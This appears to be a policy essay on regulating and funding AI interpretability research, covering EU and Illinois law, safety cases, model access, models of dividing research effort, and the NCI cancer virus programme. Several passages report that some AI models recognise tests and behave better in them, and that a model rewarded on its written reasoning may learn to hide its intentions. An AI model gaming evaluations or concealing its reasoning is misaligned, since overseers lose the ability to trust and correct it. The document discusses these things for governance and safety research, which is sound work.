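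The Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, gave companies more time by postponing the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the high-risk list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But Article 86 depends on a classification in the postponed part of the Act, and few people are likely to rely on it before the end of 2027.

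Neither article prescribes a method. A bank could try to comply by using attributions, counterfactuals or a model simple enough to read. The delay gives researchers another sixteen months to improve these methods for the uses on the list, but it also lets a bank that had planned to buy a tool in 2026 postpone the purchase.

### Prescribing a method, a result or an audit

A stricter law might require every lender to use integrated gradients, the attribution method that divides responsibility for a model's output among the entries on a form. An inspector could easily check that a lender had used it. But the results depend on the neutral input the form is compared with, so the legislature would have to choose one or let lenders pick whichever made them look best. Lenders would also have little reason to buy tools from rival schools of interpretability until the legislature amended the law.

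A law could instead require companies to produce a result, such as telling each rejected applicant about a change that would have reversed the decision. A company could use any method to find that change, and an inspector could check the answer by submitting the altered application. In an unsettled field, this is safer than requiring a particular method, provided that people who disagree about methods can agree on whether a company has produced the result.

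The Illinois law on advanced AI, SB 315, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), they must review the framework every year and publish a justification for any important change within 30 days. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year. Similar laws in California and New York require no audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

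The auditor checks compliance with the law's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This is narrower than checking whether a model is safe. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes between assessors who check how a developer reached its conclusions and assessors who apply independent methods. Illinois seems to require mainly the first kind. If a developer's framework relies on behavioural tests, an auditor can confirm, without looking inside the model, that the developer ran them.

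An audit could even discourage ambitious promises, because a promise to detect deception from a model's activations is harder to verify than a promise to run a fixed set of questions. But the law will also create work for people who can test safety claims. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that they have roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the law requires.

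Safety cases require more of the developer. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power and some other dangerous industries have long relied on them. The developer chooses the argument. Britain's AISI considered it sufficient to show that existing models lacked the ability to cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Once a model has that ability, the argument fails, and the developer must show instead that monitoring would catch any attempt to cause such harm or that the model has no tendency to attempt it. Since some models recognise tests and behave better in them, evidence from inside the model could become valuable.

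*Safety Cases Explained* suggests that trying to write a safety case can also guide research by exposing where the argument lacks support. Anthropic tried this in 2024 with outlines that it did not claim were complete. It wrote that a full case could easily be hundreds of pages long and should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. But there is no agreed way to build a safety case for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the alignment community's versions from the standpoint of established safety engineering.

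In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). Some of the guidelines prescribe a method, such as keeping a model's written reasoning hidden from automated graders, because a model rewarded for what it writes there may learn to hide its intentions. Others come closer to specifying a result, such as the guideline that developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds at which training stops. Developers could measure that recognition by reading the model's reasoning or by examining its activations, so researchers from several schools could compete to provide the measurement.

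OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November they were among its internal processes, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. According to *Research and releases*, OpenAI also trains monitors that use a model's internal activity to interrupt forbidden behaviour. This is a practical use for interpretability, though nothing shows that safety cases led to it. OpenAI chose these standards itself and can relax them, while a company under a legal duty would need the legislature's or regulator's consent.

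### Access to a model's internals

Demand for explanations does little to help researchers who can't examine a model's internals. Someone who can only send text to a model and read its replies can look for counterfactuals by trial and error, but can't train a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder on its activations.

In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) called on the US government to promote computational transparency, meaning the ability to inspect a model's internal calculations. They claimed that American companies' secrecy was already affecting what researchers studied. Work on reasoning models, which write out long deductions before they answer, had concentrated on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which outsiders could look inside. Bau and colleagues considered OpenAI's reasoning models better, and OpenAI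 had released such models earlier, but outsiders could not inspect them.

They gave no publication counts, and OpenAI released the weights of two reasoning models five months later. But the explanation is plausible, because many interpretability methods cannot run without access to a model's internals. By controlling that access, a company can steer which topics researchers choose without having any view about the research.

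Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service that lets researchers examine the internals of large models without copying the parameters, which stay on secure machines. A researcher writes code that specifies which activations to read or change, and the service runs it with the model on those machines and returns the results. The model's owner can monitor the work and limit how much anyone downloads.

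| Access | What an outside researcher can do | What the company keeps private |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Change the input and compare the answers | Internal activity, parameters, training details |
| Open inference, as with NDIF | Also read and change activations as the model runs | Parameters, training details |
| Open parameters, as with DeepSeek R1 | Also copy and retrain the model | Training details |

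With open inference, an outside researcher could repeat an experiment such as the one in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company subtracted the direction that corresponded to recognising a test. The researcher could also subtract a random direction of the same size to see whether the behaviour changed as much.

Access of this kind helps researchers with rival theories at once. One group can train a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations, another can train a linear probe on the same activations, and a third can disable components to test a circuit. An agency that pays for access doesn't have to decide whether features are real. Each school can also test its rivals' claims on the same model, which makes it harder to dismiss a bad result as a peculiarity of someone else's system.

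Open inference doesn't help every school of interpretability research equally. Researchers who study how abilities emerge during training need earlier versions of the model and often its training data, which open inference doesn't provide. Those who build models to be readable from the start mostly need computing power.

Download limits may also favour some methods over others. Suppose each word produces 10,000 activations at the layer under study, each stored in two bytes. A linear probe that uses one set of activations for each of the 4,046 prompts in DeepMind's experiment would need about 80 megabytes of data, while a sparse autoencoder trained on a billion words would need 20 terabytes. A model with 500 billion parameters, also stored in two bytes each, takes up only one terabyte, so a limit strict enough to stop someone from downloading the model would also stop a researcher from downloading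 the autoencoder's training data. She would have to train the autoencoder inside the service. Bau and colleagues therefore want the government to provide dedicated computing, as well as funding and a group to write technical standards.

Two of them also co-founded organisations that would benefit from wider access. McGrath co-founded Goodfire, and a co-author co-founded Transluce, a research laboratory that audits models. The paper's prediction that interpretability will decide which country leads in AI goes well beyond its evidence, but the case for access doesn't depend on that prediction.

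Law can also restrict outside access to models. The Illinois framework must describe how a developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, and the simplest protection is to keep outsiders away. Security and access do conflict, since a thief could misuse a stolen model. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, treats outside access and the threats it brings as a single problem. Giving auditors access also doesn't replace giving it to researchers, because an auditor works for a client and may not be free to publish what they learn about the models.

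Government purchasing is a milder way to open models to outside researchers. The Federation of American Scientists wanted agencies to prefer interpretable systems, which would require officials to rank systems by interpretability. Officials could more easily prefer suppliers that let outside researchers inspect their models' internal activity, because they can check whether a supplier gives this access without knowing which theory of interpretability is right.

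### Duties that no method can yet meet

If no available method can do what a law requires, companies may try to comply by producing documents instead. In May 2026 OpenAI published a governance framework that applied relevant parts of its existing approach to "specific regulatory obligations". Such a document makes a company's practices easier to criticise, but the company can describe what it already does without doing new research.

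In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for thirty years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. Those engineers understood the aircraft far better than anyone understands a large language model. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of AI systems with more dangerous capabilities, so a legal duty to do so could easily produce hundreds of pages of unsupported safety claims.

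Supporters of strict duties can reply that a legal requirement sometimes leads people to develop the method needed to meet it. In 1970, when carmakers had no practical way to cut major exhaust pollutants by about 90%, the US Congress required them to do so within a few years. Regulators had to postpone the deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. Inspectors could measure a car's emissions regardless of the technology used to reduce them.

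Counterfactual explanations fit this pattern on a smaller scale. The legal demand encouraged researchers to adapt an existing technique, and anyone with access to the model can check whether a given counterfactual is correct. There is no equivalent of the exhaust test for a duty to explain how a model reasons, because the schools of interpretability research disagree about what would pass.

The reply therefore works when a regulator can check whether a duty has been met. For other duties, a government would learn more by requiring developers to state what their evidence cannot establish and to let outside researchers test their remaining claims. For instance, if a bank claims that its tool shows how a model reached a decision, a researcher could scramble the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes.

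## Dividing support among rival theories

Access to AI models can help several schools of interpretability at once, but a researcher funded to spend the year on one theory isn't working on its rivals. An agency that considers the field unsettled still has to decide how many people to support on each theory. Philosophers of science have studied this problem with simple mathematical models since 1990. Their models can't be used to calculate the right budget for sparse autoencoders, but they show what the best division of support depends on.

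### Why not everyone should work on the favourite

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or guess at the structure and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance of finding it, so every chemist uses X-rays. If only model-building can find the answer, the community never gets it, even though no chemist misjudged the evidence.

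A forum post, *research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, objects that people who only wanted the truth would spread out across theories on their own, since they would know how much evidence was still to come. They would also have a better chance to contribute by working on a neglected idea. Kitcher partly anticipated this objection. He accepted that a scientist can believe one theory and work on another, but thought this made sense only for someone who considers what everyone else is doing. Those scientists still have to work out how many people each theory needs.

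Suppose there are 100 researchers and two theories, A and B, exactly one of which is right. The agency gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. If a theory is right, n researchers working on it succeed before the deadline with probability

1 − e^(−n/s).

This is one of the two formulas Kitcher used. A larger s means a harder problem. When n equals s, the chance of success is about 63%, and each extra researcher adds less than the one before. With n researchers on A and the rest on B, the overall chance of success is

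P(n) = 0.7 × (1 − e^(−n/s)) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−(100−n)/s)).

It pays to move people from B to A until the next person would add as much to one as to the other. At that point

0.7 × e^(−n/s) = 0.3 × e^(−(100−n)/s),

and taking logarithms gives

n = 50 + (s/2) × ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 50 + 0.42s.

With s = 40, the best split is about 67 to 33. With s = 200, the formula gives about 135 researchers on A, which is more than there are, so everyone should work on A. The same is true whenever s is 118 or more.

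| Researchers on A and B | Chance of success, s = 40 | Chance of success, s = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 92 and 8 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 67 and 33 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

On the easier problem, the hundredth researcher on A adds very little, because the other 99 will probably find the answer if A is right. The first researcher on B adds about five times as much. On the harder problem, A is still short of people, so its hundredth researcher adds more than the first on B. Splitting therefore makes more sense when there are many researchers, when the problem responds quickly to effort, or when the theories are about equally likely.

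The formula assumes that the first person to work on a theory contributes the most. In Kitcher's other formula, progress is slow until a theory has a critical mass of people, then speeds up and levels off. Suppose 40 researchers are enough to develop either theory fully. The agency can then develop both, but one researcher who leaves A for B achieves almost nothing alone. If either theory needs 100 or more, everyone should work on A. A minority theory may therefore need a sizeable group or none at all, and forty small grants spread over forty ideas could leave every idea with too few people to make much progress.

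### Dividing researchers by credit

Kitcher then asked what would happen if the chemists cared only about winning a prize. He assumed that everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. A crowded method then becomes less attractive because more people compete for the same prize, so some chemists move to the less promising method. If the problem responds quickly to effort, they divide roughly in proportion to the odds, or 70 to 30 in the example above.

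At s = 40 the prize works less well. Researchers stop switching when 92 are on A and 8 are on B, which gives the community a 0.68 chance of success. That is better than having everyone on A but well short of the best split. At that point, one more researcher would add about three and a half times as much to the community's chance by joining B as by joining A. But a newcomer to A also gets a share of the chance that the other 92 have already created, so their own odds of winning the prize are about the same on either theory. An agency therefore can't assume that researchers competing for a prize will divide themselves in the best way.

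Michael Strevens was more optimistic about science's actual reward system. Under the priority rule, the first scientist to make a discovery gets all or nearly all the credit, however close others were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), he explained the rule as a way to distribute resources among research programmes for the greatest benefit to society. His explanation assumes that scientists respond to credit and can roughly judge each programme's prospects. It is most persuasive where making the same discovery again adds little value.

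Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, later examined how the priority rule might fail to direct scientists from overcrowded ideas to fruitful new ones. The rule also rewards new findings whether or not they hold up. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Strevens's defence of the rule depends on strong assumptions about replication, and that the rule systematically discourages scientists from repeating one another's work. This matters in interpretability, where researchers need repeated tests to learn which methods work outside the examples that made them famous.

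Kitcher and Strevens also had in mind competition to solve problems with a clear end point. Kitcher assumed that scientists can recognise any answer as correct or incorrect. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, accept such models for problems that need to be solved only once, like the structure of DNA. They think most research is different, because scientists pursue related questions and one group's success gives the others more to do.

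They therefore simulated scientists exploring a landscape. Each location represented a way of studying the topic, and its height represented the importance of what that approach would reveal. Some scientists ignored everyone else, some tended to follow approaches others had tried, and some, called mavericks, avoided those approaches. Groups of only followers did worse than scientists who ignored one another, while groups of mavericks did far better. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive.

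Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape model fits interpretability better than a race does, because one successful explanation would raise new questions rather than end the field. But Weisberg and Muldoon assumed that scientists working on a topic agree, or nearly agree, about which results are important. Researchers in the ambitious and pragmatic programmes don't. An approach that seems important to someone who wants complete explanations may seem unimportant to someone who wants a monitoring tool.

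### Settling on a theory too soon

In Kitcher's race to find the molecule's structure, nobody learns anything about either method until someone succeeds. Kevin Zollman studied what happens when researchers change their minds as results come in. Doctors in his model choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one whose success rate they don't know. The new drug in fact works 50.1% of the time. Each doctor starts with a random opinion of it. In every round, they give 1,000 patients the drug they think is better, then use Bayes's rule to update their opinions from their own results and those of some colleagues.

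Doctors learn about the new drug only while someone is using it. If they all see the same unlucky run of results, they may all give it up, and then no new evidence will appear to change their minds. Zollman (2007) found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, but that it then takes longer to reach the right answer. When doctors sit in a ring and see only their two neighbours' results, bad luck in one place doesn't lead everyone to abandon the drug.

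A more detailed 2010 version of the model gave similar results and showed that stubborn opinions could protect a community as isolation did. But when doctors were both isolated and stubborn, they could fail to agree at all. Zollman concluded that disagreement is useful only for a time, and that a community should keep rival theories alive long enough to test them and then drop the ones that fail.

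For *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's simulations with different numbers, at least 10,000 times for each setting. With ten doctors, raising the better drug's success rate from 50.1% to 51% reduced the ring's advantage over the fully connected group to less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% the advantage vanished. Enlarging the community also removed most of the benefit. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups found the better drug 99.12% of the time. Rings always found it, but they took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected groups.

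Limited communication helps only when learning is hard because there are few researchers, small batches of data and little difference between the theories. Rosenstock and colleagues also studied a related model in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. If they did this often enough, the connected groups could do better than the rings, though this advantage also shrank when the better option was easier to identify. Temporary disagreement was valuable across the models they discussed.

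*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives some reason to keep worrying. In its model, each person makes several choices in a row and so has a reason to experiment early, but there is still some chance that the community never settles on the better option. This holds in every version of the problem, for any fixed number of choices per person, though the chance may be small in many cases.

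Parts of interpretability probably resemble the difficult cases. A few teams produce much of the influential work, and a disappointing result from one of them can quickly change what others attempt. The DeepMind team may well have been right to lose confidence in sparse autoencoders, since other groups also had negative findings. But if everyone stopped working on them, nobody would find out whether a better training method could solve the problem.

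Restricting communication in response would still be a mistake for an agency. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to share less data where good data are scarce. They prefer that some researchers keep investigating an unpopular theory, and that the field set stricter standards for how much evidence is enough to accept or reject one. An agency can fund both without limiting what researchers share.

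### Unknown odds and short timelines

The most obvious weakness of the worked example is that nobody knows whether A's chance is really 0.7. But uncertainty about this number doesn't by itself justify spreading support more evenly. Suppose the agency thinks A's chance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The average is still 0.7, and because the formula for success multiplies each theory's probability by a fixed number, the best split is still 67 to 33.

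There are better reasons to spread support when the odds are in doubt. Experts who give A a 0.7 chance of being right may be overconfident, particularly if most of them belong to school A. Lowering the figure to 0.6 changes the best split to 58 to 42 on the easier problem and to 91 to 9 on the harder one, where the best split at 0.7 had nobody on B. An agency may also want to avoid the worst outcome. With s = 40, an even split gives a 0.71 chance of success whichever theory is right, whereas putting everyone on A gives no chance if B is right.

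The example also assumes that either A or B is right. If there is a 20% chance that both are wrong and the odds between them stay the same, the best split is still 67 to 33, but the chance of success falls from 0.74 to 0.59. To recover that loss, the agency would need to fund a third theory. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* treats the assumption that research strategies all succeed or fail together as unsatisfactory, but some interpretability methods do share assumptions. Sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens both look for directions in a model's activations. Funding both protects the agency if one method is flawed, but not if looking for directions is the wrong approach.

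Both theories may also be partly right. Attribution might be enough for a loan applicant, while an engineer who wants to repair the model needs a circuit. If each theory can solve a different part of the problem, success with one does not make the other redundant, so the case for supporting both is stronger. If neither part is useful without the other, the agency needs to bring both theories above their critical mass.

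The argument for concentrating support is that time may be short. Suppose that the number of years of work matters, and that s is 200 divided by the number of years available. Then s is 40 with a five-year deadline and 200 with a one-year deadline. At odds of 0.7 and 0.3, the agency should put everyone on A if it has less than about twenty months. People who expect very powerful AI within a year or two can therefore accept Kitcher's account of dividing labour and still back one approach.

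Kitcher's treatment of theory choice leads to a similar conclusion. He compared putting everyone on the favourite with giving both theories enough people to be tested properly. Dividing is better if

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, and p is the chance that a true theory, given enough people, overcomes its current problems. The benefit is u₁ if everyone works on the true theory from the start (with an equal loss if everyone works on the false one), and u₂ if the community divides and finds out which is true. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and p = 0.6, dividing is better if u₂ is more than two-thirds of u₁. A deadline reduces u₂ because it leaves the community less time to use the answer.

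This is a serious argument, but it requires the agency to know the deadline as well as the favourite. If the agency thinks s = 40 and s = 200 are equally likely, the best split is about 74 to 26, much closer to the 67 to 33 that is best for the easier problem. Putting everyone on A lowers the chance of success by nearly ten percentage points if there is plenty of time, while splitting 67 to 33 lowers it by only about three if there isn't.

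AI agents could weaken the argument further. If they made each researcher five times as productive, five years' work would take one year, and the best split would go back to 67 to 33. The gain would be smaller if the agents all made the same mistakes or had to wait for scarce computing power.

For interpretability as a whole, spreading support seems the better default, because experts disagree about how likely each theory is to succeed and how soon results are needed. Concentrating support makes more sense for a specific tool that someone needs soon, such as a monitor for harmful requests. Good evidence already supports using linear probes for that task, so an agency with a year to spend its money would have little reason to give a third of it to an untested rival.

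### Reserved shares

The simplest way to sustain work on a minority theory is to set aside money for it. In the worked example, a 20% reserve for B achieves most of the possible gain on the easier problem and loses less than two percentage points on the harder one. The reserve also corrects for researchers' tendency to crowd onto the favourite, and protects schools that have nobody on the review panel.

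The agency should count all the researchers in the field, not only those it supports. If companies and other funders already support 80 people on A and none on B, an agency that can support 20 more should put them all on B. The agency's portfolio would look reckless in isolation, but the field as a whole would be split 80 to 20. This reasoning supports UK AISI's preference for neglected areas.

Deciding what counts as a minority approach is difficult because applicants may describe a small variation on the leading method as a rival. The agency could ask them which assumption of the leading theory they reject, and what result would show that they were wrong to reject it. A small reserve divided among many schools could also leave each with too little support to make progress. The reserve needs an end date, because a permanent one would keep funding a theory after the evidence had turned against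 it, which is the kind of lasting disagreement Zollman warned about.

### Staged funding

The agency can also support several theories for a while, test them, and then move money towards the ones that do well. Suppose it uses the equivalent of 10 of its 100 researchers to run a test that favours the right theory 80% of the time. A good result for A raises its probability from 0.7 to about 0.90, and the agency puts the other 90 researchers on it. A good result for B lowers A's probability to about 0.37, and the best split becomes 34 on A and 56 on B. Testing raises the overall chance of success from 0.74 to 0.76 when s = 40, and from 0.28 to 0.29 when s = 200, so a good test can be worthwhile even under a short deadline.

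But a test that favours the right theory only 70% of the time does more harm than good, lowering the chance at s = 40 to 0.73. In an unsettled field, the agency will find it hard to know how reliable its test is. The schools may also disagree about whether the test is fair, so the agency should publish it, along with the consequences of each result, before distributing the money. The test could, for example, require each theory's supporters to predict a model's behaviour in cases chosen by the theory's critics.

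Staged funding also favours theories that produce results early. Neural networks might have failed a two-year test in the 1990s. Researchers who expect such a test will avoid slower projects. Funders could partly remedy this by reducing a theory's funding after its first failure instead of ending it, so that a few people can keep working. Researchers also need enough notice to finish their experiments and pay their students. Otherwise only those who can afford to lose a grant will apply.

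### Partial lotteries

Review panels can usually recognise very weak proposals, but they may have little basis for ranking the good ones, and members may break ties in favour of their own school of thought. In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and perhaps fund a few outstanding ones, and a random draw decides among the rest. The lottery costs little to run and reduces the panel's influence over which theories are funded. It also lets the agency evaluate the call by fairly comparing applicants who won the draw with those who lost.

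A lottery does not guarantee variety, however. Suppose 40 proposals pass review, 36 from school A and four from school B, and there is money for ten. School B will win one grant on average, but there is a 30% chance that it will win none. A lottery mostly reproduces the mix of applicants, and if A is fashionable, most applicants will come from A. The agency could hold a separate draw for each school, but that would again reserve a share for each one, and somebody would have to define the schools.

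Lotteries are also wasteful when reviewers can tell which proposals are best, so they are easiest to defend for small exploratory grants, where reviewers know least. Funders should have an argument for a theory before awarding a grant large enough to build an institute around it.

### Shared tools

An agency can also spend money on things that every school uses, such as computing, access to large models or collections of test cases. If shared tools made everyone twice as productive, s would fall from 200 to 100, and the best chance of success would rise from 0.28 to 0.44. No reallocation of the same researchers could raise it as much. Splitting would also become barely worthwhile again, and the best split would be 92 to 8. Shared tools also make it easier for researchers to switch theories, since they can take their code and skills with them.

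Shared tools risk favoring the theories they are built on. A free library of ready-made sparse autoencoders makes experiments easier for one school of thought, and students may choose that school because they can start right away. Access to the raw activations is fairer to the other schools. Shared test cases carry a similar risk, since researchers in every school will learn to succeed on the same examples.

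Common tools also spread results faster, which helps a community correct mistakes but can lead everyone to the same conclusion at once. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes how a group can preserve variety while it is still deciding, either by searching a wider range of solutions or by slowing the spread of results. An agency that pays for shared tools has good reason to choose the first. It could set aside part of the computing time for experiments that the most popular software does not support.

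## When funders commit to one theory early

Some funders have put most of their money behind one theory and organised a field around it. A few of these programmes succeeded spectacularly, and others missed their goal but produced something useful. The results depended a good deal on how much researchers had already settled when the funding began.

### The search for a human cancer virus

In 1911 Peyton Rous showed that a virus caused tumours in chickens, but few cancer researchers took an interest in viruses until the 1950s, when Ludwik Gross and others found several that caused cancer in mice. One virus produced twenty-three types of tumour in hamsters. If viruses also caused human cancers, a vaccine might prevent them. Congress gave the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) an extra $1 million for research on viruses and cancer in 1958, according to *An Administrative History of the National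 Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* by Baker, who helped plan the work and later directed the institute.

In 1964 the National Cancer Institute started what became the Special Virus Cancer Program, with a budget of $10 million. Researchers had strong evidence from animals that viruses could cause cancer, and a suggestive link between one virus and Burkitt's lymphoma, an African cancer. According to *Protecting children* (Scheffler, 2019), the programme went ahead even though cancer specialists continued to deny that human cancer viruses existed.

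The institute borrowed its planning methods from space and military programmes. It charted vaccine development in five phases and funded research through contracts, which let its staff direct the work more closely than grants did. By 1971 the budget had reached $36 million, according to *Special Virus Cancer Program* (Wade, 1971) in the journal Science. Three branch chiefs each controlled at least $6 million, the amount the NIH's whole virology panel awarded that year.

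The National Cancer Act of 1971, which began what became known as the war on cancer, added $100 million to the National Cancer Institute's budget, according to The Cancer Letter. Viruses were one of the Act's four main research targets, and Scheffler (2013) writes in *Political Viruses* that discovering a human cancer virus and developing a vaccine had seemed close in the late 1960s.

In the second half of 1971, three groups funded by the programme each announced a probable human cancer virus. Rival laboratories in the programme decided that the first was a mouse virus that had contaminated the cells, though later tests left this less certain. The second group had grown human cancer cells in cats, so its rivals called its discovery a cat virus. The third group announced its virus in response to the second. After seven years and more than $100 million, the programme's laboratories had no common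 standard for success. Wade suggested that its managers could at least have set minimum criteria for announcing a human cancer virus.

In February 1975 the NCI was again convinced it had isolated a human cancer virus, according to a headline in The Cancer Letter's *NCI To Slow New Center Development To Assure Funding For Existing Commitments* (1975). That claim did not hold up either.

### The outside reviewers

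Almost all the scientists Wade interviewed outside the programme's management asked him not to name them, and many said they feared losing funds. Their main complaint was that a few officials could send a whole field in one direction. Robert Huebner, the most influential branch chief, was also an active researcher with his own theory, and many virologists thought his part of the programme existed almost entirely to support that theory.

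The programme did have review panels. Of the nine members on Huebner's, six held programme contracts worth about $2.1 million altogether, two worked for the NCI, and one was independent. According to members of one panel, they could approve a contract without giving a reason, but had to justify a vote against it in writing. An abstention in effect counted as approval. Members often received the documents on the morning of the meeting.

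In 1973 the NCI's advisory board asked a committee under the biologist Norton Zinder to examine the programme. According to The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* (1974), the committee found that, until the previous June, contractors had often sat on the panels that reviewed their own contracts. In one year the programme had distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, an average of about $320,000, while the NIH's 2,000 virology grants averaged $60,000. The committee wrote that the programme's targets had become fuzzy as its funds grew, and that it seemed "to have become an end in itself". It wanted the NCI to end every contract within three years and let outsiders compete for the money.

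But Zinder's committee considered a viral cause "probable" for some human cancers, said that most scientists agreed, and recommended continued support. Replacing the contractors on Huebner's panel with independent virologists might therefore have improved the research without changing its direction. The NCI replied that the basic issue was whether contracts were the best way to support the research (Cancer History Project, 1974).

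### What the virus programme produced

The NCI decided to break up the programme in 1980. Vincent DeVita, a later director of the institute, put the programme's cost at almost $1 billion. The history site Bunk gives a figure of more than $6 billion for 1964 to 1978, and inflation may explain part of the difference.

The virus theory turned out to be partly right. About one in six cancers has a viral origin, according to MIT News, but there is no single human cancer virus. According to the review *Viral oncogenesis in cancer*, researchers identified HTLV-1, which causes a rare leukaemia, in 1980 and found two high-risk human papillomaviruses in cervical cancer in 1983. NCI scientists later helped invent a cancer vaccine, which protects against papillomaviruses.

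The programme had largely passed over DNA viruses, the group that includes papillomaviruses. Wade wrote that its contractors had helped to largely rule out DNA viruses, such as the 31 adenoviruses, as causes of human cancer. The work on adenoviruses may have been sound, but it couldn't justify a conclusion about other families of DNA viruses.

In 1969 Huebner and his colleague George Todaro proposed that people and animals inherit viral genes in all their cells. One of these genes, which they called the oncogene, would make a cell cancerous if radiation, chemicals or ageing activated it. According to *Kirsten Ras oncogene*, their evidence came mainly from strains of mice that developed leukaemia at different rates. In 1976 Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus found that the cancer gene in Rous's chicken virus had come from a normal chicken gene. Huebner and Todaro were right that normal cells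 carry genes that can cause cancer, but wrong that those genes came from viruses.

The programme also paid for standardised cells, purified viruses and antibodies, which few laboratories could have produced themselves. Baker credits these materials, and the techniques that came with them, with preparing scientists to study AIDS. In the same period, Howard Temin and David Baltimore discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that lets some viruses copy their RNA into DNA. It later helped researchers identify HIV. The programme did not fund the discovery, but it had supplied Baltimore with virus, and it then gave other laboratories $4.5 million worth of virus for work on the enzyme.

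One scientist close to the programme told Wade that ordinary grants could have achieved everything the contracts did for between a tenth and a sixth of the cost. Nobody can check this, and many of the critics depended on grants themselves. DeVita and Baker also had reasons to defend the spending. Their best argument is that the programme supplied materials that would have been useful whichever theory of cancer was right. Pierotti (2017), in *The molecular understanding of cancer*, attributes the failure of the wider campaign to how little scientists knew, since they still disagreed about whether cancer came from viruses or from other external agents. This fairly explains why no general vaccine or cure arrived on schedule.

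### Oncogenes and a standard set of techniques

Cancer researchers soon gathered around another theory, this time with much less central planning. This new version of oncogene theory held that cancer begins when certain normal genes change and start to drive uncontrolled growth. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, Fujimura (1988) interviewed scientists and officials and observed laboratories to find out why researchers adopted it. The theory spread together with recombinant DNA techniques for cutting, copying and reading genes.

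Fujimura calls this combination a package. In the mid-1970s only a few leading laboratories could do such work, but by 1982 a beginner could follow recipes in a published manual and order most of the materials by post. Supporters of the theory also gave away probes, pieces of DNA used to find a particular gene. One laboratory had so many requests that a technician worked full-time making and sending probes. A student could identify a protein, copy and sequence its gene, and expect to publish fairly quickly.

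The NIH listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. The category was new in 1983, so some of this growth may reflect how staff labelled projects. But funding did shift, since NIH support for genetic manipulation in cancer research also rose, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

Researchers and the NCI both had something to gain from the oncogene theory. Tumour virologists needed a new direction after the attacks on the virus programme, and the NCI could present oncogenes as the return on its investment. DeVita told Fujimura that he explained the theory to members of Congress by pointing at one of them and saying that he and that member both had genes believed to cause cancer. A graduate student who moved from immunology to oncogenes recalled his professor advising him, "There's the funding, go for it."

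Other research lost support. DeVita said that the NCI had cut chemotherapy by about 30% over six years, on scientific grounds. The Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center shifted its emphasis from immunology to molecular biology. Immunotherapies have since become standard for several cancers, though nobody can say whether they would have come sooner if more laboratories had kept working on immunology.

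Doctors now treat some leukaemias and lung cancers with drugs that block the products of particular oncogenes, so the theory behind this bandwagon was useful, but it was incomplete. *Stem Cell Theory of Cancer* describes an experiment in which two researchers injected Rous's virus into four-day-old chick embryos. The cancer gene became active, but no tumours formed. Cells from the same embryos did form tumours when the researchers grew them outside the embryo, which suggests that a cell's surroundings can suppress the effect of an oncogene. The standard package made it easy to study a gene but was much less help for studying those surroundings.

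Unlike researchers in the virus programme, the oncogene researchers had common probes and techniques that let laboratories repeat one another's experiments. They could therefore settle many disputes about particular genes even while they disagreed about how cancer develops.

### Wartime medical research

Supporters of directed research often point to American medicine in the Second World War. According to Sampat, in *Taking Stock*, the government's Committee on Medical Research mostly funded work on specific problems it wanted solved quickly, and it coordinated the laboratories and companies involved. The results included mass-produced penicillin, malaria treatments and blood substitutes.

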